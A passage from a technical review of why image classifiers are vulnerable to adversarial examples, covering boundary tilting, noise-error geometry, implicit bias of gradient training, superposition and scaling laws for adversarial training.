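Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones for the same change in the input. So adversarially trained networks are more linear, the opposite of what one would expect if linearity itself were the weakness. The two sets of results are consistent if vulnerability comes from steep slopes, because a linear function with a gentle slope is robust.

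### When linear classifiers are safe

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) objected to the linearity argument even for linear classifiers. The perturbation's effect grows with the number of inputs, but the score of the unaltered image may grow just as fast, and the ratio between them determines whether the predicted class changes.

Whether a shift of 5.9 matters depends on the image's own score. Suppose we centre the pixel values so that each is 0.5 above or below zero. If the signs of the weights were unrelated to the image, its score would typically be 0.01 × 0.5 × 388, or about 1.9, and the attack would outweigh it. If every weight matched the image's pattern, the score would be about 753 and the attack would hardly matter. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes the related objection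 that the size of the change an attacker needs depends on how far the image lies from the decision boundary.

Tanay and Griffin enlarged the handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions did not make the classifier easier to fool.

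They also constructed a linear task with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker who starts with an image from the black class and follows the classifier's gradient turns the right half grey at the decision boundary. Continuing past the boundary turns it white, and the image then belongs to the other class. So a linear classifier can be safe from small perturbations even with 10,000 inputs.

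### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin proposed a different explanation, based on the angle of the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's answer changes. If all the images lie in a thin, flat sheet, the boundary can be pictured as a wall that crosses the sheet at right angles, with one class on each side. Tilting the wall until it lies almost flat against the sheet, without moving the line where the two meet, leaves every image on its correct side but close to the wall. An attacker can then reach the wall by taking a short step out of the sheet, where there are no images.

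In a real dataset, the sheet has some thickness. Suppose the data follow a bell curve in each direction, with a million times less variance in the thin direction than along the sheet. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° then changes the label of only 0.2% of the images, but it shrinks the typical distance to the boundary to about 16% of what it was. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from MNIST, using a flat boundary across a direction in which the digits hardly vary. The boundary cut off only 0.01% of the digits, but the average Euclidean distance from a digit to the boundary was 0.084.

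Training may tilt a boundary because the thin direction helps to separate the classes. The tilt then raises accuracy, as in the two-Gaussian model, by exploiting a useful, non-robust feature. Training may also tilt a boundary only because the tilt fits chance patterns in the training sample. Such a tilt is a bug, and Tanay and Griffin found that stronger regularisation, a penalty that favours simpler solutions, reduces it. Boundary tilting is therefore compatible with either explanation of adversarial examples, and does not show how much each contributes.

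Later results fit the idea that ordinary training leaves the boundary poorly controlled away from the data. Kindermans and Staats found that training with Gaussian noise, which thickens the sheet, removed most adversarial errors on their artificial task. The remaining errors resembled ordinary test errors. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by undoing the tilt. This would explain why perturbations made for adversarially trained networks stay closer to the range of natural images.

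### Where the weights come from

The formula $\varepsilon n m$ accounts for the sizes of the weights but not for what they respond to. Training a linear classifier gives large weights to inputs that help predict the label. Tanay and Griffin's weights for the digits look like the average 3 minus the average 7, so an attack that follows them makes a 7 slightly more like a 3. Much of this pattern is in the sizes of the weights, which the sign function discards. Goodfellow and colleagues had looked at the signs of similar weights and thought that people would not readily recognise any connection with 3s and 7s.

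The linear explanation of transfer also depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues write that networks trained on different images learn similar weights because learning algorithms generalise. This means the weights capture patterns that hold beyond one training set, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues later called useful features. Linearity can explain how many weak patterns combine into a strong effect, but not whether those patterns are predictive. If a classifier has overfitted, some of its weights reflect chance, and the effects of these flaws will add up in the same way.

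It is also unclear how closely linear classifiers of digits resemble deep networks for photographs. The perturbations that fool the linear classifiers are visible and have large, smooth shapes, while those that fool the deep networks look like fine noise. Tanay and Griffin see this difference as a reason to doubt that both kinds of perturbation have the same explanation.

### Errors in random noise

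Arguments from geometry try to do without any account of what a network has learned. One of the simplest starts from mistakes on noisy images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered an image with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. Suppose the decision boundary is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part follows a single bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies are errors, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

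$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $\mu$ of the curve below it.

For an error rate of 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 2.33σ. The length of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 388σ for 150,528 inputs, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. With σ = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the nearest error is at a Euclidean distance of 0.23. Spread evenly over the image, that would change each value by less than a sixth of a brightness level. A network that is fairly reliable in heavy noise can therefore still misclassify an image after a change too small to see.

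Real boundaries curve, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. However, an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, so a flat boundary does not describe everything around an image.

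The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to the noisy copies themselves, whatever the shape of the boundary. It implies that a flat boundary keeps errors as far as possible from the typical noisy copy, so if a classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong, at least half of all copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. But the theorem doesn't cover the clean photograph at the centre, and Ford and colleagues mention an adversarially trained MNIST network that resists small perturbations without doing any better in noise.

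The link to noise provides a simple check on defences. Several published defences that later attacks broke had also failed to reduce errors in noise, so testing them on noisy images would have exposed them. But the link leaves open why noise confuses networks when people can still recognise the objects. Training on noise helps only partly. One CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

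### Spheres, cubes and smooth generators

Other researchers have looked for limits that apply to clean data. They use concentration of measure, which means that when a boundary splits a high-dimensional shape into two sizeable parts, almost all of the shape's volume or surface area tends to lie close to that boundary. For example, almost all of the surface of a sphere with hundreds of dimensions is very near the equator, whereas much of an ordinary globe's surface is far from it.

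Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. One network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet when an attacker moved a point along the inner sphere, where the correct label stays the same, the nearest error was on average only 0.18 away. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

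"Adversarial Spheres" proves that a classifier with error rate $\mu$ on the inner of two concentric spheres has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$. For a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.1. Three quite different networks came close to this limit, so they were nearly as robust as their error rates allowed.

The limit applies only to classifiers that make errors, and the task has a perfect solution. A small network with squared units learned this solution when given unlimited data. With a million training points, most of its 500 coefficients were wrong, although its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. The adversarial examples here came from too little data, so they are bugs. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another method that produces a nearly perfect, robust classifier for the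 spheres from a modest amount of data.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to the cube of all possible images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image of that class is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of a different answer, with probability at least

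$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

$U$ is the highest density of the class, which would be 1 if its images were spread evenly over the whole cube. In that case, ε = 1 is enough for 99.97% of images. With 150,528 inputs, this ε amounts to less than one brightness level per input.

But the guarantee weakens quickly as images become less spread out. If the class fills a cube with sides half as long, $U$ is $2^{150{,}528}$, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 129, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by a third of its full range. Natural images are far more concentrated than this. For the max norm, the theorem gives no guarantee at the usual limit of 8/255, even for evenly spread images.

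Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used a more realistic description of images. They assumed that a generator turns a list of $d$ random numbers into a picture, and that a small step in those numbers changes the picture by at most $L$ times as much. If no class covers more than half of the pictures, any classifier changes its answer within a distance η of a random picture with probability at least

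$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

A distance of 2$L$ is enough for 83% of pictures. If $L$ is 1 and a typical picture has length $\sqrt{d}$, that distance is 20% of the length when $d$ is 100 and 2% when $d$ is 10,000.

The limit for CIFAR-10 was estimated with a generator that used 100 random numbers. For at least a quarter of the images, some perturbation no longer than 10% of the image's length must change the classifier's answer. The actual figure was about 0.02% for two ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The limit therefore allows a classifier to be about 500 times more robust than the ordinary networks, so it explains very little of their vulnerability.

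Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two accurate classifiers must share perturbations that change both their predictions. This could explain transfer without non-robust features, but only at the much larger distances where the limit applies. The proof also does not show that a perturbation made for one classifier will work on the other.

### What natural images are like

A limit on robustness that holds for every classifier must also hold for people. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) counts human vision as evidence that robust classifiers with low error rates exist. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people resist small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many independent inputs.

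Gilmer and colleagues found direct evidence that some of these limits do not apply to real data. They constructed a region that contained 1% of MNIST digits but lay an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network with a lower error rate, 0.7%, had errors only 1.3 away. So the geometry of the digits did not force the network's errors to be so close. MNIST varies a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, unlike a sphere, which extends equally in every direction.

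More pixels do not necessarily make a task harder either. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the Euclidean perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier, which is the same change per pixel. CIFAR-10 images were far easier to attack than digits enlarged to nearly the same number of inputs, even after adversarial training. They attribute this difference to the greater complexity of the photographs. They conclude that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the size of the perturbation allowed.

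Recent work has kept to this narrower view. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says the result on spheres is a warning about geometry but probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies similar mathematics to networks with random weights, so it does not settle what training adds.

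### Input size and the network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that classifiers are at fault, because higher resolution gives more information and should make recognition easier. They also correct the claim that an attack's effect grows in proportion to $n$, the number of inputs. It grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, because networks usually start training with random weights whose size shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 1/388 would reduce the 5.9 in the earlier example to about 1.5.

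They proved that this growth holds for standard networks before training, almost regardless of architecture. To test whether it persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a similar network at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but gradients and vulnerability still grew roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. Copied pixels add no new patterns, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks and how they learn. Tanay and Griffin's strongly regularised linear classifier showed no such growth.

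Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on image size, as if the networks had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels. On real photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, it gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness than training on shrunken versions, so the extra detail was useful. But even adversarially trained networks had much larger gradients on test images than on training images, and the gap widened with input size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training images, networks tend to return towards the large, random gradients they had before training.

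## Architecture and training as causes of vulnerability

Enlarging an image by copying its pixels makes an ordinary network easier to fool, even though the copies add no information. Some of the vulnerability must therefore come from the network or its training. People who attribute it to the network may be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different experiment to test.

| Claim | Keep the same | Change | Supporting result |
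|---|---|---|---|
| This kind of network is vulnerable whatever the data | Architecture and training method | Dataset | Every dataset produces a vulnerable network |
| Training finds a fragile solution where a robust one exists | Dataset and architecture | Weights, either trained or set by hand | Both networks are accurate, but only the hand-set one is robust |
| Some architectures are more vulnerable than others | Dataset and training method | Architecture | Accuracy differs under the same attack |

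### Vulnerability whatever the data

The best evidence that adversarial examples can arise without any training data comes from untrained networks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) summarises several proofs that ReLU networks with random weights have small adversarial perturbations around any fixed input. The first proof, from 2020, required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. Two proofs from 2021 extended the result to general two-layer networks and to many deeper ones. Training starts from random weights, so a network is probably vulnerable before training begins, though training could remove this weakness.

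Ilyas and colleagues built a "robustified" training set by reconstructing images from the features of an adversarially trained network. Engstrom and colleagues present this set as a counterexample to any theory in which a standard ingredient of architecture or training causes vulnerability on every dataset. Their examples of such ingredients are ResNets, stochastic gradient descent (training on small random batches), batch normalisation (a step that rescales signals inside the network) and having more weights than the data require. Networks with all these ingredients became more robust when only the training images changed.

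Stronger attacks weaken this argument but do not overturn it. When retested with these attacks, networks trained on rebuilt images kept some robustness to small perturbations but almost none at the usual max-norm limit of 8/255. So the training images affect how robust a network is, but nobody has shown that changing them is enough to make it robust to perturbations of the usual size.

Nakkiran's dataset of black and white squares is a clearer counterexample, because a ResNet trained on it becomes vulnerable only when it memorises wrong labels. The architecture therefore doesn't make a network vulnerable on every dataset, though it may do so on every realistic set of photographs.

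### One hundred clusters

A simple example shows how a classifier can be fragile on data that allow a robust one. Suppose that images fall into 100 tight clusters, 50 in each class. The cluster centres $c_1,\dots,c_{100}$ are at right angles to one another, and each has length $L$. A linear classifier can add the centres of the positive class, subtract those of the negative class, and answer with the sign of

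$$w^{\top}x,\qquad\text{where}\quad w=\sum_{j=1}^{100}y_j\,c_j$$

and $y_j$ is the class label, +1 or −1, of cluster $j$.

This classifier classifies every centre correctly. An image at a positive centre scores $L^2$, because the other 99 centres are perpendicular to it and contribute nothing. But $w$ has length $\sqrt{100}\,L=10L$, so moving the image by $L^2/(10L)=0.1L$ against $w$ reduces the score to zero, and moving it any further in that direction reverses the answer.

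The attack changes the image slightly in each of the 100 directions. It lowers the image's component along its own centre from $L$ to $0.99L$, and adds a component of $-0.01L$ along each of the other 49 positive centres and $+0.01L$ along each of the 50 negative ones. In units of $L^2$, the score is now 0.99 − 0.49 − 0.50 = 0.

Giving each image the label of the nearest centre is far more robust, because the altered image is still very close to its original centre and far from every other. Two centres are $\sqrt2\,L$ apart, so an attacker must move the image half that distance, or about $0.7L$, to change the answer.

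No linear classifier can separate the two classes and keep every cluster centre more than $0.1L$ from its boundary. If one did, the averages of the two classes would be more than $0.2L$ apart, but they are exactly $0.2L$ apart. The architecture of a linear classifier therefore rules out a robust solution. A network with a hidden layer can do much better, because it can use a separate unit for each cluster, but training may not find such a solution.

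### Why small weights can be fragile

A large network can fit the same training data in many ways. A training method's tendency to produce one kind of solution over others is called its implicit bias. Researchers usually study this bias because it helps explain why networks do well on new images, but it can also lead to networks that are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

The main theorems concern ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assume gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and one of two common loss functions. Earlier work had shown what happens once such a network classifies all its training images correctly. The weights keep growing, but their direction settles on a solution to the first-order conditions of the problem

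$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training image } x_i,$$

where $\theta$ contains all the weights and $\Phi$ is the network's output. In other words, training favours the smallest weights that still give every training image a clear score. (The first-order conditions do not guarantee that the weights are the smallest possible.) In a linear classifier, the smallest weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the images. With a hidden layer, this is no longer guaranteed.

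Vardi and colleagues give an example with $d$ training images, each of length $\sqrt d$ and each along its own axis. One network has a unit for every image, with a threshold so that the unit outputs zero until the input is halfway to that image. A second network removes the thresholds and halves the weights. Both networks give every training image a score of exactly 1 or −1, as its label requires, so the bias towards small weights favours the second.

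The second network, which has no thresholds, is much more fragile because all its units for the opposite class begin to respond as soon as an image moves slightly towards them. If $d$ is 10,000, each image has a length of 100. The network with thresholds withstands perturbations of length up to about 50, while a perturbation of length 2.8 can reverse the answer of the network without them.

### What the theorems prove

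Vardi and colleagues proved that this also happens for any training set of nearly perpendicular images of equal length, provided that there are few enough of them and both classes are well represented. A wide enough network can fit the $m$ training images and withstand perturbations proportional to $\sqrt d$, but gradient flow converges to a network that perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ can fool. The sum of the positive training images minus the sum of the negative ones gives a single perturbation direction that works for all the images.

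The theorem covers only the training images and applies only when there are fewer images than input values. In experiments, the effect persisted well beyond these limits. With 1,000 input values and about 31,600 training images, one small perturbation still reversed the answers for all the images with the lowest scores, which made up at least 92% of the set. In another test, networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units were almost equally easy to fool.

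Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new images. Their data form $k$ round clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt d$. They proved that gradient flow converges to a network that classifies new images accurately but can be fooled by a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. They also constructed an accurate network, with one unit per cluster, that withstands perturbations of up to $\sqrt d/8$. Making the trained network wider does not remove this vulnerability, and the theorem holds for any starting weights from which training fits the data.

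The result also offers an explanation of why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. Apart from its sign, the perturbation has the same direction, given by a sum over cluster centres, for every image and every network that gradient flow can reach. It therefore transfers between all these networks, but it would not fool a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. Transfer in this case depends on both the shared data and the shared training method.

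The theorem's conditions are far from those of real photographs. If the images have 3,072 input values, as in CIFAR-10, and the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular, each centre has a length of about 55. If images typically lie at a distance of 1 from their centre, the theorem's assumption then allows at most nine clusters. Having 100 such clusters would require images with about 44,000 input values. Tighter clusters raise the limit of nine, but never above about 300. The theorem therefore proves that training can miss a robust solution, but does not show that this happens on photographs.

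Both theorems are also limited to describing where training ends up if it continues forever. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a finite number of steps of ordinary gradient descent on similar data, starting from very small weights and training only the hidden layer. Each unit's weights came to match the sum of all the cluster centres in its class, so the network behaved much like the linear classifier in the example. The proof requires the number of input values to grow as the tenth power of the number of clusters, but the network learned the same sums in an experiment with 10 clusters and 3,072 input values.

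### A feature of the data or a product of training

By the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, the summed direction in the 100-cluster example is a useful, non-robust feature of the data. Its correlation with the label is 1, because $w^{\top}x/L^2$ equals 1 at every positive centre and −1 at every negative one, but an attacker with a Euclidean budget of $0.2L$ can lower that correlation to −1.

The same data also allow a robust solution, which uses the centres separately. The data make the fragile feature available, and training a ReLU network selects it. The vulnerability therefore comes from both the data and the training method, and changing either might remove it.

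The example also helps to interpret the experiments on relabelled images. Suppose an attacker moves every centre $0.2L$ towards the other class and swaps its label. Each image's score in the direction of $w$ now matches its new label. By symmetry, the widest-margin linear classifier on these relabelled images again has weights in the direction of $w$, so it classifies all the original centres correctly. The perturbations carry information about the classes, as Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their experiments. But a network could have classified the original data equally well without using the fragile direction. Success on a relabelled set therefore shows that a network relies on a useful pattern, but not that it had to rely on that pattern to classify the original data.

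Some fragile directions, however, are not useful. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points with random labels, so the training data could not help predict the labels of new points. The networks were fragile in a direction that summarised only their own training sets, so this fragility was a bug. The same implicit bias can produce either bugs or reliance on useful, non-robust features, depending on whether the training data have a pattern that extends to new images.

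### Finer labels

If a network adds up clusters because the labels do not distinguish them, more detailed labels should help. Li and colleagues proved this for their clustered data. A network trained to predict the cluster learned a separate direction for each one. When the researchers used its predictions to choose between the original two classes, it withstood perturbations of size proportional to $\sqrt d$, the best possible up to a constant factor.

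The finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues also constructed a network that classifies every cluster correctly but is still fragile. Gradient descent finds the robust network instead, so its implicit bias helps in this case.

They then tested the idea on photographs by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 to choose between the groups and another to name all ten classes, then used the second network's scores to pick a group. The network trained on ten classes was more robust to Euclidean gradient attacks. The same was true when the task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones.

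These comparisons keep the images and most of the architecture the same, so they give good evidence that coarse labels can make a network more vulnerable. But the effect is limited. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network already learns from all ten labels, and small perturbations still fool it on almost every image. Finer labels, such as breeds or parts of objects, might reduce vulnerability further.

### Different units

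Another way to change the implicit bias is to change the network's units. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed a polynomial ReLU, whose output for an input $x$ is

$$\frac{\max(0,\,w^{\top}x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}},$$

where $w$ is the unit's weight vector. With $p=1$ this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, the new unit gives the ordinary ReLU's output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the weights. It therefore responds weakly to inputs that only roughly match its weights.

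In the 100-cluster example, a unit that points towards the average of the 50 positive centres has a cosine of only 0.14 with each of them. With $p=3$, its response to each centre is 2% of an ordinary ReLU's. Early in training, an ordinary unit turns towards the sum of all the images that activate it. The new unit gives more weight to the images closest to its current direction, so it tends to settle on one cluster.

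Min and Vidal's 2024 paper proved only part of this. Their 2025 paper, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, completed the proof for $p$ above 2. On tight, perpendicular clusters, gradient flow without adversarial examples finds a classifier that withstands perturbations of almost $0.7L$, and no accurate classifier can do better. The proof assumes very small starting weights, equal numbers of images from each cluster and a squared-error loss, which is not the usual choice for classification.

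In a test with 20 clusters and 2,000 input values, ordinary gradient descent with $p=3$ came close to this limit. An ordinary ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with smooth tanh units and a linear classifier did not, so the type of unit mattered more than depth on this task.

Min and Vidal trained small networks to tell odd from even digits in images of handwritten digits, and attacked them with perturbations bounded in the max norm. Larger values of $p$ made the networks more robust, and networks with $p$ above 1 were slightly more accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary ReLU network. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the explanation from the cluster model only partly applies.

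### Slow progress towards robustness

A training method may also tend towards a robust solution but take too long to reach it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied this in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, using a network with two ReLU units and two training points, at −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at zero. Gradient descent converges to this boundary, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance after $t$ steps is proportional to $1/\ln t$.

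The reason is that the boundary lies at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2},$$

where $w_1,w_2$ are the two units' weights and $b_1,b_2$ their biases. The top of the fraction approaches a constant set by the starting weights, while the bottom grows only as $\ln t$. Halving the remaining distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss becomes small long before then, and its gradient shrinks with it, so each further step moves the boundary less.

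In simulations with several common ways of choosing the starting weights, convergence was at least as slow as the theorem predicts. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, because they can contain small parts that behave in the same way. This is plausible but unproven. Linear classifiers converge much faster when the step size changes as the loss falls. Slow convergence also limits what we can conclude about fragile solutions from the theorems about infinitely long training, because a real network may stop training well before it reaches those solutions.

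### Comparing architectures on photographs

Ordinary networks for photographs differ somewhat in robustness. Engstrom and colleagues found that AlexNet was more robust than VGG, another older convolutional network, but that neither was much more robust than a ResNet. They also measured the robustness of individual layers by comparing how far a small perturbation could move a layer's output with how much that output typically differed between two images. The first few layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The later layers were not, so robust early layers were not enough to protect the final answer.

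Convolutional networks are harder to compare with attention networks (transformers). A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, while an attention network compares distant parts of the image directly. The perturbations that Wu and colleagues made with attention networks also fooled convolutional ones, so the two designs share weaknesses, but either could still be more vulnerable. A fair comparison would need the same training images, the same random changes to them, similar numbers of weights and similar accuracy without an attack. Otherwise, differences in any of these could explain a difference in robustness.

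Frei and colleagues discuss earlier proofs that, under certain assumptions, a network needs many weights to fit its training data without being overly sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Their own theorem shows that having enough weights does not ensure that training will produce such a network.

Without adversarial training, no architecture has removed the vulnerability on photographs. The polynomial ReLU comes close to the best possible result only on artificial clusters.

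### Model size and data under adversarial training

Larger networks and more data do improve robustness when networks are trained on adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained eight convolutional networks from one family, ranging from 6 million to 316 million weights. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to produce between 5 million and 100 million more. They limited perturbations to a max norm of 8/255 throughout.

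They fitted the results with a formula for the loss:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. The values of $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the generated images are. With realistic images, the most efficient approach was to increase the size of the network and the amount of data at roughly the same rate.

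Their best network trained on 300 million generated images and classified 74% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 71% for the previous best. They also found that earlier work had allocated its computing power inefficiently. A network a third the size of the previous leader, trained with the same amount of computing, was one percentage point more robust. By contrast, changing the architecture in earlier work raised accuracy under attack only from 70.69% to 71.07%. That result covers one modification within one family of networks, so it does not rule out larger gains from a different design.

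The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited realistic data. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the paper's best network used. The prediction is uncertain because it extends so far beyond the measurements, and it applies only to this architecture and training method. Progress since then has been slow, and the leading score on RobustBench was 75.28% by 2026.

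Some of the remaining 10% would not be the network's fault. Bartoldson and colleagues had people check a small sample of the attacked images, and estimated that about 10% no longer matched their original labels. The attack had changed what those pictures appeared to show, so a network that gave the original label would no longer be clearly right.

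## Features that share too few dimensions

Another explanation of adversarial examples is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet chooses between 1,000 classes using only 512 numbers. If the network gives each class its own direction in this 512-dimensional space, some of the directions have to overlap. Evidence for one class then slightly changes the scores for others, and an attacker can add up many of these slight changes.

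### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe a layer's activity $h$ as a sum of feature directions,

$$h=\sum_i a_i\,v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, with a length of about 1, and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. A feature in this sense is any property of the input that the network represents, such as fur or brickwork, whether or not it predicts the label. The network reads feature $j$ by taking the inner product of the activity with that feature's direction:

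$$v_j^{\top}h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,v_i^{\top}v_j.$$

The sum on the right is called interference, the false signal that other features cause because their directions overlap with $v_j$. Perpendicular directions would cause no interference, but a space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ of them. It has room for vastly more directions that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition means using such overlapping directions to store more features than there are dimensions.

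Rare features can share dimensions with little error. Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension by giving them opposite directions. A positive number represents the first feature and a negative number the second, and a ReLU sets the reading for the absent feature to zero. This fails only when both features are present and partly cancel out, which happens once in 10,000 inputs if each is independently present in 1% of them. The ReLU is essential because, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a purely linear reading would miss at least half of each feature's variance, however rare the features were.

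Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass a list of features through a narrow layer and then rebuild the list. With five features and two dimensions, when all five features were usually present, a network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

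### How small nudges add up

Suppose the directions of 100 features each have an inner product of 0.1 with the direction of a target feature. Each of the 100 is present in one input in 1,000, with a strength of 1. When one is present, it adds 0.1 to the target's reading, and the network can cancel this by subtracting 0.1 before the ReLU. Two or more are present together in only about one input in 200, so the overlap does little harm on ordinary data.

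An attacker can instead raise all 100 features by 0.01 each. The change has a Euclidean length of √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, and it moves the target's reading by 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1. A change of the same length to only one of the 100 features would move the reading by 0.01, a tenth as much. Doubling the increase in each feature takes the reading past the amount the network subtracts. Ordinary inputs almost never contain 100 rare features at once, so training does little to protect the network against this.

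The best attack also raises the target feature itself. Before the subtraction and the ReLU, an attack of length ε can move the reading by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\sum_{i\ne j}(v_i^{\top}v_j)^2},$$

which is 0.14 in this example, compared with 0.1 if all the directions were perpendicular. For $n$ features spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the square root equals $\sqrt{n/m}$. Storing 100 features in 20 dimensions therefore makes an attack about 2.2 times as strong, or five times as strong in terms of squared error.

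That is a modest increase for a single layer. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the effect compounds because the false readings in one layer become inputs to the next. Gorton and Lewis do not test this, since their small networks have only one hidden layer.

### Toy networks under attack

Elhage and colleagues attacked their small networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension, as the calculation suggests. Unlike a bug caused by overfitting, this vulnerability would not necessarily shrink with more training data, because overlapping storage can be the best solution even with unlimited data. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from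 superposition, since there are convincing explanations that do not involve it.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks and varied how often each feature appeared, from every input to one input in ten. Rarer features led to more superposition and more vulnerability. They then trained new networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In one pair they compared closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

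But vulnerability depends on more than the number of features per dimension. Networks became temporarily more robust when their features formed opposite pairs, perhaps because raising one feature in a pair only pushes the other's reading below zero, where the ReLU sets it to zero. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition.

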